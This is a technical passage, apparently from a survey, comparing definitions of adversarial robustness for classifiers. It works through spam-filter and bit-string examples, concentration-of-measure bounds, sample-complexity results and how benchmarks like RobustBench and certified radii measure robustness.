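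CI is at least as strict as PC, because it requires h to be constant on the ball and also correct at x. It is also at least as strict as the strong definition, which also allows h(x') = c(x'). Where the true label changes within the ball, ER requires h to change its output, while CI requires the output to stay the same. Neither is stricter in general, so none of the four definitions is always the strictest.

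The same conflict exists between ER and PC, and it gives one more inequality:

ER risk + PC risk ≥ τ

If x is safe under PC, h is constant on the ball. If x is also safe under ER, h equals c there, so the true label is constant too. Every point counted in τ is therefore vulnerable under at least one of the two definitions. The perfect spam filter meets the bound exactly at a budget of one word, with an ER risk of 0 and a PC risk of 3/4.

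Tramèr and colleagues describe this conflict as a trade-off between sensitivity and invariance. Training a classifier to give the same answer on both sides of a true class boundary protects it from sensitivity-based attacks but exposes it to invariance-based ones. If the ball around a point crosses such a boundary, no training method can make that point safe under both ER and CI.

### Three classifiers on an interval

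A one-dimensional example, constructed here, shows how the choice of definition affects the ranking of classifiers. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], let the true label be 1 if x ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let the budget be r = 0.15. The label-change rate is τ = 0.30, because the points between 0.35 and 0.65 are within r of the true boundary.

The first classifier answers 1 from 0.6 upward, so it errs between 0.5 and 0.6. The second is exact. The third always answers 0.

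| Classifier | μ | ER | PC | CI | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Since x is uniform, each risk is the length of the vulnerable part of the interval. Here is the calculation for the classifier with its threshold at 0.6.

- Under ER, x must lie within 0.15 of the error region, so the vulnerable points run from 0.35 to 0.75.
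- Under PC, x must lie within 0.15 of the threshold, which gives the points from 0.45 to 0.75.
- Under CI, the same points are vulnerable, because the error region already lies among them.
- Under the strong definition, only points with true label 1 can be attacked, because the classifier's only mistake is to answer 0. They run from 0.5 to 0.75.

The exact classifier makes no errors, so its ER and strong risks are 0. Its prediction changes at 0.5, so the points from 0.35 to 0.65 are vulnerable under PC and CI. The constant classifier is wrong from 0.5 upward. Under ER, every point from 0.35 upward is vulnerable, because an attack can move it into that region or it is already there. Under PC, no point is vulnerable, because the prediction never changes. Under CI and the strong definition, only the points that are already wrong count as vulnerable.

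ER and the strong definition both rank the exact classifier first, the threshold at 0.6 second and the constant classifier last. PC ranks the constant classifier first, with the other two tied. CI ranks the constant classifier last but does not distinguish the exact classifier from one that mislabels a tenth of the inputs.

The point 0.47 shows why the strong risk can be lower than both the ER risk and the CI risk of the same classifier. With the classifier's threshold at 0.6, moving this point to 0.55 succeeds under ER, because the true label becomes 1 and the output stays 0. Moving it to 0.61 succeeds under CI, because the output becomes 1. No single move succeeds under both ER and CI, so the point is safe under the strong definition.

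The position of the errors also matters. Suppose a classifier is correct everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.8, where it answers 0. Its standard risk is still 0.10 and its ER risk is still 0.40, but its strong risk rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Every point within reach of this error region has the true label 1, so no attack into the region changes the true label. The PC and CI risks rise to 0.60 because this classifier changes its answer in three places.

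How classifiers rank under CI also depends on the budget r. The exact classifier's CI risk is 2r for budgets up to 0.5, while the constant classifier's stays at 0.5. Once r exceeds 0.25, the constant classifier has the lower CI risk. The exact classifier's ER and strong risks remain 0 at every budget.

Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme case of this reversal, where the interval is divided into stripes with alternating labels, each as wide as the budget. Practically every point is within reach of the other class, so τ = 1. The Bayes-optimal classifier follows the stripes and has a standard risk of 0 but a CI risk of 1. A constant classifier, which gives every point the same label, is wrong on half the interval, so its standard risk and CI risk are both 1/2. Under ER the order is reversed. The Bayes-optimal classifier has a risk of 0, and the constant classifier has a risk of 1 because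 every point is in or next to a stripe that it mislabels.

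## A direct comparison on a simple learning problem

Diochnos and colleagues calculated the ER, PC and CI robustness of the same classifiers on a problem that includes the three-word spam filter as a small case. The inputs are n-bit strings, all equally likely, and distance is Hamming distance. The ground truth c and the classifier h are both monotone conjunctions, which are rules that list some of the bits and output "yes" exactly when every listed bit is 1. In the spam example, the true rule lists "winner" and "prize", and the filter's rule also lists "claim".

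Let |h| and |c| be the number of bits that each rule lists. The listed bits fall into three groups:

- m shared bits, which both rules list
- u missing bits, which only c lists
- w superfluous bits, which only h lists

So |c| = m + u and |h| = m + w. The classifier errs when a string meets one rule but not the other, which gives

μ = 2^(−|h|) + 2^(−|c|) − 2 × 2^(−(m+u+w))

For the three-word filter, m = 2, u = 0 and w = 1, so μ = 1/8 + 1/4 − 2/8 = 1/8, as before.

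### Counting the bits to flip

Under prediction change, an adversary who wants to turn a "no" into a "yes" must change every 0 among the bits that h lists. On average half of those bits are 0. A string that already meets the rule has no such zeros, but it still takes one flip to turn its "yes" into a "no". These strings have probability 2^(−|h|), so

PC robustness distance = |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|)

Under the corrupted-input definition, the new output must differ from c(x). If c lists many bits, c(x) is nearly always "no", and the adversary must again make h answer "yes" by changing every 0 that h lists. Diochnos and colleagues prove that the CI distance lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2. Counting the flips exactly, a calculation added here, gives

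CI robustness distance = |h|/2 − (w/2) × 2^(−|c|) + 2^(−(m+u+w))

The second term removes the zeros of strings whose true answer is "yes", because for those strings a "no" from h is already a success. The third adds one flip for each string that meets both rules. When c lists many bits, both terms are tiny, so CI and PC give almost the same distance.

The error-region definition leaves the adversary an easier route. A string is in the error region if it meets one rule and not the other, so the adversary can meet the shorter rule and leave a 0 in some bit that only the longer rule lists. This takes at most one flip for each bit of the shorter rule, plus one more if the string would otherwise meet the longer rule too. The distance is infinite if h = c. In all other cases, Diochnos and colleagues prove that

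min(|h|, |c|)/16 ≤ ER robustness distance ≤ min(|h|, |c|) + 1

The lower bound is loose, and in their experiments the distance was about half of the smaller size. When h lists every bit of c and w others, the exact value is easy to find. The adversary must change every 0 among the bits of c, and needs one more flip only if all w superfluous bits are 1:

ER robustness distance = |c|/2 + 2^(−w)

For the three-word filter this is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 bits, the figure found earlier by going through the eight strings.

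The PC and CI distances therefore grow with the length of the learned rule h, while the ER distance grows with the length of the shorter of h and the target rule c. Adding superfluous bits to h makes it look more robust under PC and CI, but barely increases its robustness under ER once h is longer than c.

### Risk at a fixed budget

The full version of the paper also gives formulas for adversarial risk. Let N(k, r) be the number of ways to choose at most r of k bits. For any budget r of at least one bit,

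PC risk = N(|h|, r) / 2^|h|

This is the share of strings with at most r zeros among the bits that h lists. The CI risk has an extra case. If r is at least 1 but less than w,

CI risk = 2^(−|c|) + 2^(−|h|) × [N(|h|, r) − 2^(−u) × N(w, r)]

The first term covers all strings whose true answer is "yes". Each is vulnerable, because h gets it wrong either already or after one flip. The bracket covers strings with at most r zeros among the bits of h, and the subtraction removes those already counted in the first term.

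Suppose a spam filter lists "winner", "prize", "claim" and "urgent", while the true rule still lists only the first two. With a budget of one word, the formula gives 1/4 + (5 − 3)/16 = 3/8. A direct count also finds six vulnerable strings out of 16, made up of the four spam emails and the two legitimate ones that lack only "winner" or only "prize". Once r reaches w, the subtracted amount equals the first term, so the CI risk equals the PC risk.

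For ER risk, Diochnos and colleagues give lower bounds. If r is at most m/2, the bound is

ER risk ≥ μ × N(m, r)

Every misclassified string has a 1 in all m shared bits. Setting up to r of them to 0 gives a string that both rules reject, but the adversary can change those bits back within the budget. Each misclassified string therefore accounts for N(m, r) vulnerable strings, including itself. With 20 shared bits and a budget of 10, N(m, r) is 616,666, so even a tiny error rate can produce a large ER risk.

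If h ≠ c, the ER risk reaches 1 at a budget of min(|h|, |c|) + 1. The PC and CI risks reach 1 only at a budget of |h|.

These attacks are also easy to find. An adversary who can query a rule can submit the n strings that contain a single 0. The answer is "no" exactly when the rule lists the bit that is 0, so n queries reveal the whole rule.

### Two learning algorithms

Diochnos and colleagues then measured the three distances for rules that two known algorithms had learned. They used strings of n = 100 bits and true rules of 30 sizes (1 to 25, 30, 50, 75, 99 and 100). For each size they ran each algorithm 500 times, with a new random target and a new training sample each time, and estimated the robustness of the learned rule on 10,000 fresh random strings.

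**FIND-S** takes its name from Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*. It starts from the most specific rule and widens it whenever it fails to cover a positive example. It ignores negative examples (Riddle, 1998). Here the most specific rule lists all 100 bits and outputs "yes" only for the string of 100 ones. For each positive example, FIND-S removes from the rule the bits that are 0 in that example. It never removes a bit that c lists, since those bits are 1 in every positive example, so the learned rule can have extra bits but no missing ones.

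The algorithm received 7,232 training examples, enough to guarantee an error of at most 1% with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Only one string in 2^|c| is positive, so the sample contains on average about 28 positive examples when c lists eight bits, seven when it lists ten, and 0.007 when it lists 20. FIND-S found the target exactly for all sizes up to eight. From size 20 upward, the sample almost never contained a positive example, so FIND-S returned its initial rule of 100 bits. That rule is still very accurate because almost all strings are negative. For target sizes from 14 to 99, the average error was below 0.01%.

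For targets of 20 bits or more, the PC and CI distances were both about 50 bits, half the length of the learned rule. The ER distance was about |c|/2, or 10 bits for a target of 20, 25 for a target of 50 and 37.5 for a target of 75. The three distances are about equal again for a target of 99 bits, when the learned rule has only one superfluous bit.

For small targets, the ER distance is instead larger than the PC and CI distances. When FIND-S has found an eight-bit target exactly, the ER distance is infinite, but the PC and CI distances are only about 4 bits. The graph in the paper omits these sizes because an infinite value cannot be plotted. The ER values it shows for slightly larger targets need careful reading. Judging by the number of positive examples, FIND-S should find a nine-bit target exactly in more than 90% of runs, which would make the average ER distance infinite. The finite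 value in the graph presumably excludes those runs.

**The swapping algorithm** comes from Valiant's theory of evolvability, which treats evolution as a form of learning. *On Evolvability* (Diochnos and Turán, 2009) simplified its analysis and characterised the best approximations to a target. The algorithm keeps one rule at a time. At each step it considers the rules it can reach by adding a bit, removing a bit or swapping one bit for another, and estimates their accuracy on a sample. If some are clearly better than the current rule, it picks one of them at random. Otherwise it picks among those that are about as good, including the current rule.

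In these experiments the algorithm never listed more than eight bits. It finds targets of up to eight bits exactly and approximates longer ones with eight bits. Eight bits are enough for an error below 1%, since an eight-bit rule outputs "yes" for one string in 256 and a longer target does so for at most one in 512. Even if the two rules never output "yes" for the same string, they would disagree on less than 0.6% of strings.

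For these longer targets, the learned rule h is shorter than the target, so its length |h| determines the ER distance, as it does the PC and CI distances. All three are about 4 bits. They still differ slightly for targets of 9 to 19 bits. For example, if all eight learned bits belong to a nine-bit target, the ER distance is 4.5 and the PC distance is 4.004. From 20 bits upward, the three distances are nearly equal, though PC stays slightly above the others because of the strings that h already gets wrong.

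Diochnos and colleagues found that the rules FIND-S learns are consistently at least as resistant to attack as those the swapping algorithm learns. The size of the advantage depends on the definition of robustness. For a 20-bit target, the distance for FIND-S is about 12 times that for the swapping algorithm under the prediction-change and corrupted-input definitions, but only 2.5 times under the error-region definition.

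### Twenty true bits and eighty superfluous ones

Suppose the target has 20 bits, so an email is spam exactly when it contains 20 particular words. Suppose also that FIND-S has produced a filter that flags only emails with all 100 listed words. Then m = 20, u = 0 and w = 80, and the filter's error rate is just under 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

A random email lacks about 50 of the 100 words. An adversary must add all the missing words to make the filter flag it, so the PC distance is about 50. The CI distance is the same to within 0.0001 bits, because the two differ only on spam, which is one email in a million. A test set of 10,000 random emails has about a 1% chance of containing any spam, so the experiment was very unlikely to show a difference between PC and CI.

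The adversary reaches the error region by adding only the missing words among the 20 that matter, about 10 on average. The email is now spam, but the filter still passes it because some of the other 80 words are absent, so this attack succeeds only under ER.

The values under the strong definition come from a short calculation added here. Every string that meets the 100-bit rule also meets the 20-bit rule, so h(x') = 1 implies c(x') = 1, and the filter can err only by missing spam. The strong definition also requires the filter's answer to differ from c(x), so the original email must have been spam. Every spam email is vulnerable at a budget of one word. The filter already misses all of them except the email that contains all 100 words, and deleting one of the 80 superfluous words makes it miss that one too. No other email is vulnerable at any budget. The strong risk is therefore exactly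 2^(−20) for every budget of one word or more, and the strong robustness distance is infinite.

| | ER | PC | CI | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness distance in bits | 10 | 50 | 50 | infinite |
| Risk at budget 0 | 1 in a million | 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Risk at budget 10 | 59% | below 10^(−16) | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Risk at budget 21 | 100% | 2 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
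| Risk at budget 50 | 100% | 54% | 54% | 1 in a million |
| Risk at budget 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 in a million |

The values in the table come from the formulas above and are rounded. At a budget of 21 words, every email is vulnerable under ER and practically none is under the other three definitions. Almost all of the ER risk comes from attacks that turn a legitimate email into spam, and the strong definition excludes these attacks. Under PC and CI, the filter benefits from giving nearly every email the same label, much like the filter that labels everything legitimate.

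### What random bit strings can show

The definitions can disagree even when a classifier is highly accurate. The PC and ER distances of this filter differ by a factor of five, even though it misclassifies only about one string in a million. The factor has no fixed limit. With strings of 1,000 bits, the same formula for the sample size gives 69,615 training examples, and the training set would still contain no positive example of a 20-bit target in about 94% of runs. In those runs, FIND-S would have a PC distance of 500 bits and an ER distance of 10.

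The implications for practical classifiers are less clear. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Diochnos and colleagues pointed out that work on adversarial examples usually considers small changes that cannot alter the correct class, so truth proximity holds. In this problem, truth proximity fails and the changes are not small. Two unrelated random strings of 100 bits differ in 50 places on average, so a PC distance of 50 means the adversary must change the input as much as replacing it with another random string would. Even the 10 flips under ER change a tenth of the string.

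The same reviewer compared uniformly distributed bit strings to completely random images. Photographs are a tiny, highly structured subset of possible images, and Diochnos and colleagues accept that their results do not cover such distributions. Another reviewer asked for a learning task in which the robustness of a conjunction matters and did not find the reply convincing, but credited the paper's rigour.

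The large gap for FIND-S also depends on the rarity of positive examples. For a 20-bit target, always answering "no" is practically as accurate as using the learned rule, and a developer who saw no positives among 7,232 examples would have reason to distrust both rules. Rarity does not explain the opposite gap for small targets. A one-bit target is positive half the time and FIND-S learns it perfectly, yet the PC and CI distances are both 1 bit and the ER distance is infinite.

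The experiments also take the training sample as given, so they measure how robust the learned rules are but not how many examples a learner needs to obtain a robust rule. Gourdeau and colleagues later studied that question for the same class of rules.

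## Limits on robustness under each definition

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny. Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure. For example, a random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so about 98% of strings have between 4,883 and 5,117 ones. These strings are at most 117 flips from having equally many ones and zeros, although two random strings typically differ in about 5,000 places.

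If a classifier makes some errors in such a space, most inputs lie close to one of them. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* shows this by applying concentration twice. Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of points, and choose a distance b large enough that any set with at least half of the probability has more than 99% of all points within b of it. If fewer than half of the points were within b of the error region, the remaining points would make up more than half, so more than 99% of all points would lie within b of them. Those points would have to include part of the error region, which is impossible because the remaining points are all farther than b from it. At least half of the points are therefore within b of an error, and applying concentration again shows that more than 99% are within 2b.

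The argument covers points spread evenly over a sphere, Gaussian data, and any product distribution under Hamming distance. If typical inputs have length about n, perturbations of order √n are enough.

### The error-region bound on bit strings

Diochnos and colleagues calculated how many flips the adversary needs when inputs are uniformly random bit strings. They used Harper's 1966 theorem, which shows that among sets of a given size, Hamming balls grow most slowly when one adds every string within a given distance. The set of all strings with at most k ones is a Hamming ball, and adding every string within r flips gives all strings with at most k + r ones. An error region with the same probability as this ball grows at least as much, so the ER risk at budget r is at least the probability that a random string has at most k + r ones.

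For large n, the number of ones is approximately normal with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. To raise the risk from μ to a chosen level μ', the adversary needs at most about

r = (√n/2) × [Φ⁻¹(μ') − Φ⁻¹(μ)]

For a classifier with 1% error (μ = 0.01), Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33. When n is large, an adversary can then raise the risk to 50% with just under 1.17√n bit flips, and to 99% with just under 2.34√n. For n = 10,000, these are 117 and 234 bits, or 1.2% and 2.3% of the string. Diochnos and colleagues also prove slightly weaker bounds, 1.52√n and 3.04√n, that hold for every n. The classifier's ER robustness distance is at most about 1.17√n for large n.

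Greater accuracy helps little. If the classifier errs on only one string in a million, the same formula gives about 238 bits for a risk of 50% and 354 for 99%. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the budget for 50% risk. The bound applies unless the classifier makes no errors.

### The same geometry under the other definitions

The bounds in this subsection and the next, unless attributed to a source, are deductions made here from Harper's theorem for large n.

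Suppose each of two classes contains half of the strings and a classifier labels every string correctly. For each class, at most 1% of all strings are then more than 1.17√n bits away. The adversary can therefore move at least 98% of strings into the other class, where the classifier gives a different answer. The classifier's PC and CI risks are thus at least about 98%, but its ER and strong risks are still 0 because it labels the altered strings correctly too.

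For example, the rule that labels a string by whether at least half of its bits are 1 meets this bound. With 10,000 bits and a budget of 117, only about 2% of strings, those with very many or very few ones, are safe under PC and CI. The label-change rate τ is also about 98%, so truth proximity fails almost everywhere even though the adversary changes little more than 1% of the bits.

Imperfect classifiers cannot do much better under CI. Any classifier assigns one of its two labels to at least half of the strings, and at most 1% of strings are farther than 117 bits from that region. Strings whose correct label is the other one are safe only if they are that far away, so they add up to at most 1% of all strings. The first label is correct for 50% of strings, so at most 51% are safe in total, and every classifier has a CI risk of at least about 49%. A constant classifier has a CI risk of 50%,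 which is almost the best possible.

A constant classifier is also exempt from the PC bound. If a classifier gives each of its two labels to at least 1% of strings, however, its PC risk is at least about 99% when an adversary can change 2.34√n bits, whether or not its answers are right.

### Errors on one side only

The ER bound does not carry over directly to the strong definition. With two classes, a strong attack must leave the true label unchanged, so an attack on a negative input must end at a false positive (a negative that the classifier labels positive), and an attack on a positive input must end at a false negative. The adversary therefore has two separate target regions, each useful against only one class.

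If all of a classifier's errors are false negatives, no attack on a correctly labelled negative can succeed under the strong definition at any distance, so the strong risk never exceeds the share of positives. For example, suppose spam makes up 2% of email and a filter's only errors are missing half of it. Its error rate is 1%. At 2.34√n bits its ER risk is at least 99%, but its strong risk is at most 2% at any distance. The filter that required 100 words when only 20 mattered also made only false negatives.

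Having both kinds of error is not enough either, unless the budget is large. Suppose a classifier answers 1 for 10,000-bit strings with fewer than 5,000 ones and 0 for all others. It is wrong only on the 0.5% of strings with the fewest ones, whose true label is 0, and the 0.5% with the most, whose true label is 1. The misclassified strings that share a correctly classified string's true label are all at the opposite extreme, at least 129 flips away. At a budget of 117 bits, the strong risk is therefore still 1%, while the ER risk is about 81%.

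With a larger budget, the ER argument applies to each kind of error separately. If false positives and false negatives each make up at least 0.5% of strings, then for each of these two regions, at most 1% of strings are farther than about 2.45√n bits away. The strong risk at this budget is therefore at least 98%.

The table gives the guaranteed risks for strings of 10,000 bits with two equal classes.

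| Classifier | Budget | ER | PC and CI | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 117 bits | 0 | at least 98% | 0 |
| 1% errors, all false negatives | 234 bits | at least 99% | almost 100% | 49% to 50% |
| 1% errors, half of each kind | 234 bits | at least 99% | almost 100% | at least 96% |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove a bound under CI for attacks that must produce a chosen label, for inputs in a cube with sides of length 1. If the classifier gives the chosen label to at least a tenth of the cube, aiming for that label adds at most about 0.86 to the Euclidean distance in their bound, however many dimensions the cube has. To extend the theorem to ER, they would have to assume that the classifier already mislabels some members of each class as each other class. For a bound based on concentration, these error regions would also need enough probability.

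### How many examples a robust classifier needs

The ER bound allows robustness only when the error region is extremely small. Diochnos and colleagues (2019) show that making it that small can take an exponential number of training examples. They work in the PAC (probably approximately correct) model, where a learner receives random labelled examples and must, with a stated probability, return a classifier whose risk is below a stated level.

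Suppose the learner receives m examples, and two possible true rules differ on at most a fraction 1/(100m) of inputs. The sample has at least a 99% chance of containing none of the inputs on which the rules differ, so the learner cannot tell which rule is right. If the true rule is picked at random from the two, the learner has about an even chance of returning a classifier that errs on at least half of those inputs. Its error rate is then of order 1/m, and concentration turns this small error into a large ER risk.

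On bit strings, the bound by Diochnos and colleagues implies that the ER risk at budget b can stay below 50% only if

μ < e^(−2b²/n)

For n = 10,000 and b = 500 (5% of the bits), μ must be below about 2 × 10⁻²². By this argument, learning monotone conjunctions, which are rules that require every bit in a list to be 1, then takes on the order of 10¹⁹ examples or more. Ordinary learning of these rules takes only polynomially many.

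The general theorem also covers classifiers with flat boundaries on Gaussian data. A learner that must withstand every budget growing more slowly than n needs exponentially many examples in n. Even budgets of √n times a power of log n can require more than polynomially many examples. These results hold even if the learner is allowed an ER risk of 90%, and in natural cases they apply to at least half of the possible true rules. If an attacker can also delete a tiny share of the training set, no sample size is enough, because the attacker can remove every example that would distinguish the two rules.

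Under CI, earlier work cited by Diochnos and colleagues found that robust learning in natural settings needs only polynomially more examples than ordinary learning. This differs from the ER result, but the learner's goal is also different. Under ER, the true rule has a risk of 0, so the learner must bring its own risk close to 0. In most of the CI results, the learner only has to come close to the best robust classifier available, which may itself be poor. With two equal classes of bit strings and a budget of 1.17√n, a learner could return a constant classifier and be within about one percentage point of the best possible CI risk. Diochnos and colleagues leave open the question of when a learner can make the total CI risk small.

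#### Rules that the data cannot tell apart

If "winner" and "prize" always appear together in real mail, as in the example adapted earlier from Gourdeau and colleagues, a learner cannot tell from any amount of data which word makes an email spam. Once an adversary adds or deletes one of them, the two possible rules give different labels, so any classifier is wrong under at least one rule. With a budget of one word, its ER risks under the two rules therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

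Gourdeau and colleagues generalise this example to every nontrivial class of rules on bit strings. A class is trivial if it contains only one rule, or two rules that disagree on every string. For any nontrivial class, no learner can guarantee a low ER risk from polynomially many examples under every distribution, even if the adversary may flip only one bit. The proof uses a distribution in which every string can occur, so the result does not depend on some strings having zero probability.

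Robust learning is sometimes possible if the distribution is known to be well behaved. Gourdeau and colleagues found that polynomially many examples are enough to robustly learn monotone conjunctions on uniformly random strings of length n when the adversary's budget is at most a constant multiple of log n, but not when it grows faster.

An example with two spam rules shows why larger budgets are a problem. Each rule labels an email as spam if it contains all 40 words on a list, and the two lists have no words in common. A random email has about a two-in-a-trillion chance of satisfying either rule, so a training set of a million emails will almost certainly contain no spam under either, and the learner cannot tell the rules apart. About half of all emails already contain at least 20 of the words on the second list, and an adversary with a budget of 20 can add the rest. The email is then spam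 under the second rule but almost never under the first. The learner's classifier therefore has an ER risk of at least about 1/4 under one of the two rules.

With a budget of order log n, this attack fails whether the list is short or long. If the list is short, spam is common enough for the learner to identify the rule exactly. If it is long, few random emails are close enough to satisfying the rule. A learner that can ask for the label of any string can find the exact rule, so it avoids the problem altogether.

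The √n bound shows how an adversary can exploit an error rate that the classifier already has, while the log n result shows that a learner with limited data cannot avoid errors that the adversary can reach.

#### A limit that ER and CI share

Gourdeau and colleagues also prove a limit on computing time that holds under both ER and CI. They start with a rule that is hard to learn, repeat each input bit 2k + 1 times, and add the correct label as one extra bit. Ordinary learning is then easy, because the classifier can copy the extra bit. An adversary who may flip k bits can corrupt that bit but cannot change the majority in any repeated block. The true label depends only on these majorities, so the flips don't change it. Under either definition, a robust classifier must therefore learn the original hard rule.

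### Whether images meet the assumptions

The bounds on concentration assume that data are spread widely through the space, and photographs may not be. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that a classifier with low CI risk can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that most of its probability lies in a region whose volume is exponentially small in the number of dimensions. They call such distributions "concentrated", which is easily confused with concentration of measure.

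A point is safe only if it is farther than the perturbation budget from the boundary of the region with its label, and a high-dimensional region has almost all of its volume near its boundary. In a ball of radius 1 with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume is more than 0.01 from the surface. For a class to have low corrupted-input risk, most of its probability must lie in such a small core.

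Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that one exists if the classes are also well separated. In one of their examples, the points lie on a high-dimensional sphere. One class surrounds a fixed point, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut between them gives a CI risk of about 5% at a budget of 0.01, almost all of it from the first class. An earlier impossibility theorem gives no useful bound here, because it depends on the class's highest density, which grows without limit near the fixed point.

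These theorems concern CI, and localisation does not protect an imperfect classifier under ER in the same way. Suppose we shrink a data set, along with its classes and the classifier's errors, to half its width in every direction. This divides the volume by 2ⁿ, so the data are far more localised, but it also halves every distance to an error, which makes an ER attack easier. Wide gaps between groups of data can help, since errors in one group may be out of reach from another, but concentration can still apply within each group.

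Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation in 2026 on three image data sets: vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures. They enclosed each class in the smallest box aligned with its main directions of variation, and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n. The average λ for the seed classes rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. If the box were a cube, its side would have shrunk from 0.45 to about 0.05. λ also rose with resolution in the other two data sets.

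The estimate has weaknesses. A box needs more images than it has dimensions to have any volume. Here it has 27,648 dimensions, and the seed data set has only 300 photographs per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping and filtering the originals, which they say was a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. The box for all seed classes together also shrank, to a λ of 2.31 at the highest resolution. Much of the localisation is therefore a property of the whole data set and does not show that its classes are far apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that separation is generally intractable to test for real images.

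Even so, the measured values are large enough to undermine the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. For inputs in a unit cube and a class whose region fills less than half of it, that theorem gives

share of the class that is misclassified or vulnerable under PC ≥ 1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class and ε the Euclidean budget. If U = 2, the share is at least 98.6% at ε = 1, whatever the number of dimensions. But U is at least 1 divided by the volume of the box, which here is e^(λn). With the perturbations that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used, the right-hand side falls far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

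Their attacks still succeeded. They trained 192 networks with four architectures, with and without defences, and compared the most robust network at each resolution. To reach a 90% success rate, attacks on 400 × 400 pictures needed a smaller mean squared change per pixel value than attacks on 64 × 64 pictures, by a factor of about 6 for food pictures and more than 20 for generated ones.

The attacks became easier when measured by mean squared change, but the total Euclidean distance they needed grew from about 2.0 to 5.2 on food and from about 0.9 to 1.2 on generated pictures, because the number of pixels rose by a factor of 39. If a fixed Euclidean distance were enough at every resolution, as it is for evenly spread data, the mean squared change would have fallen by the same factor of 39. The trend is therefore in the direction the theory predicts but weaker, and the data do not meet the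 theory's assumptions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the data and their geometry or from the design of neural networks.

Bounds from concentration are also limited because they allow the errors to lie anywhere, including in arrangements that trained classifiers might never produce. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that this ignores the labels. They found that trained image classifiers tend to err in regions where the correct label is much more uncertain than in randomly selected regions. They therefore restricted the calculation to error regions with enough label uncertainty, which gives a more realistic estimate of the robustness a classifier could achieve.

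## What robustness evaluations measure

A published robustness figure is usually a single percentage or distance, and readers have to work out from the calculation which definition it follows. The common figures differ in which label they compare predictions with, which points they count and whether they can overstate or understate robustness.

| Figure | Output compared with | Counted over | Definition | Possible error |
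|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under attack | True label of x | All test points | 1 − CI risk | Too high |
| Attack success rate | True label of x | Usually the points that h labels correctly | PC and CI agree | Too low |
| Certified radius | h(x) | A single point | PC | Too short |
| Certified accuracy | True label of x | All test points | 1 − CI risk | Too low |
| Verification query | A label named in the query | A single point | PC or CI | May be inconclusive |

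None of these figures uses the true label of x', so none of them measures error-region or strong risk directly.

### Robust accuracy under attack

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of image classifiers, counts a perturbation as successful if the output on x' differs from the correct label of x, which is the corrupted-input condition. Robust accuracy is therefore 1 − CI risk on the test set. The leaderboard takes its budgets from earlier papers, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. The main budget is 8/255 per pixel value for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The benchmark thus assumes truth proximity and does not test it.

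Checking every permitted x' is computationally infeasible for networks of realistic size, so RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Two follow the gradient of a loss, adjust their own step sizes, and differ only in the loss they use. Another looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. The last, Square Attack, works without access to the network's internals. Each attack runs only on the points where the earlier ones failed.

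A point that survives all four attacks counts as robust, although another attack might still succeed on it. The reported accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and 100% minus the reported accuracy is a lower bound on the CI risk. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found with other attacks. For its leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021, a further attack lowered the accuracy only from 66.58% to 66.56%.

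Results from different attacks do not always agree so closely. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two strong attacks that are limited to changing a few pixels of an image. Across the CIFAR-10 models tested, the first attack succeeded on 455 points that the second missed, and the second succeeded on 263 that the first missed. An evaluation with either attack alone would have counted hundreds of vulnerable points as robust.

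Some defences also make attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. For example, a network that first rounds its inputs to a few values can have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, produce random outputs or solve an optimisation problem for each input. They accept that this biases the leaderboard, but prefer the bias to listing accuracies that are far too high.

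*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench had evaluated at 8/255. The most robust, a MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has 93.6% accuracy on unperturbed images and 75.28% robust accuracy, about nine points above the best robust accuracy in 2021. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* describes progress on the leaderboard as having plateaued, and the models in Bunzel's survey all date from 2024 or earlier.

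### Certificates and verification queries

A certificate proves that no attack within some distance can succeed, so its errors run the other way: a point without a certificate may still be robust. Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain one. Developers add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x many times, run an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and output the most frequent label. This procedure is itself a classifier, and h stands for it here. If the ordinary classifier gives the label h(x) with a probability p above 1/2, then h gives the same label at every point whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

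R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

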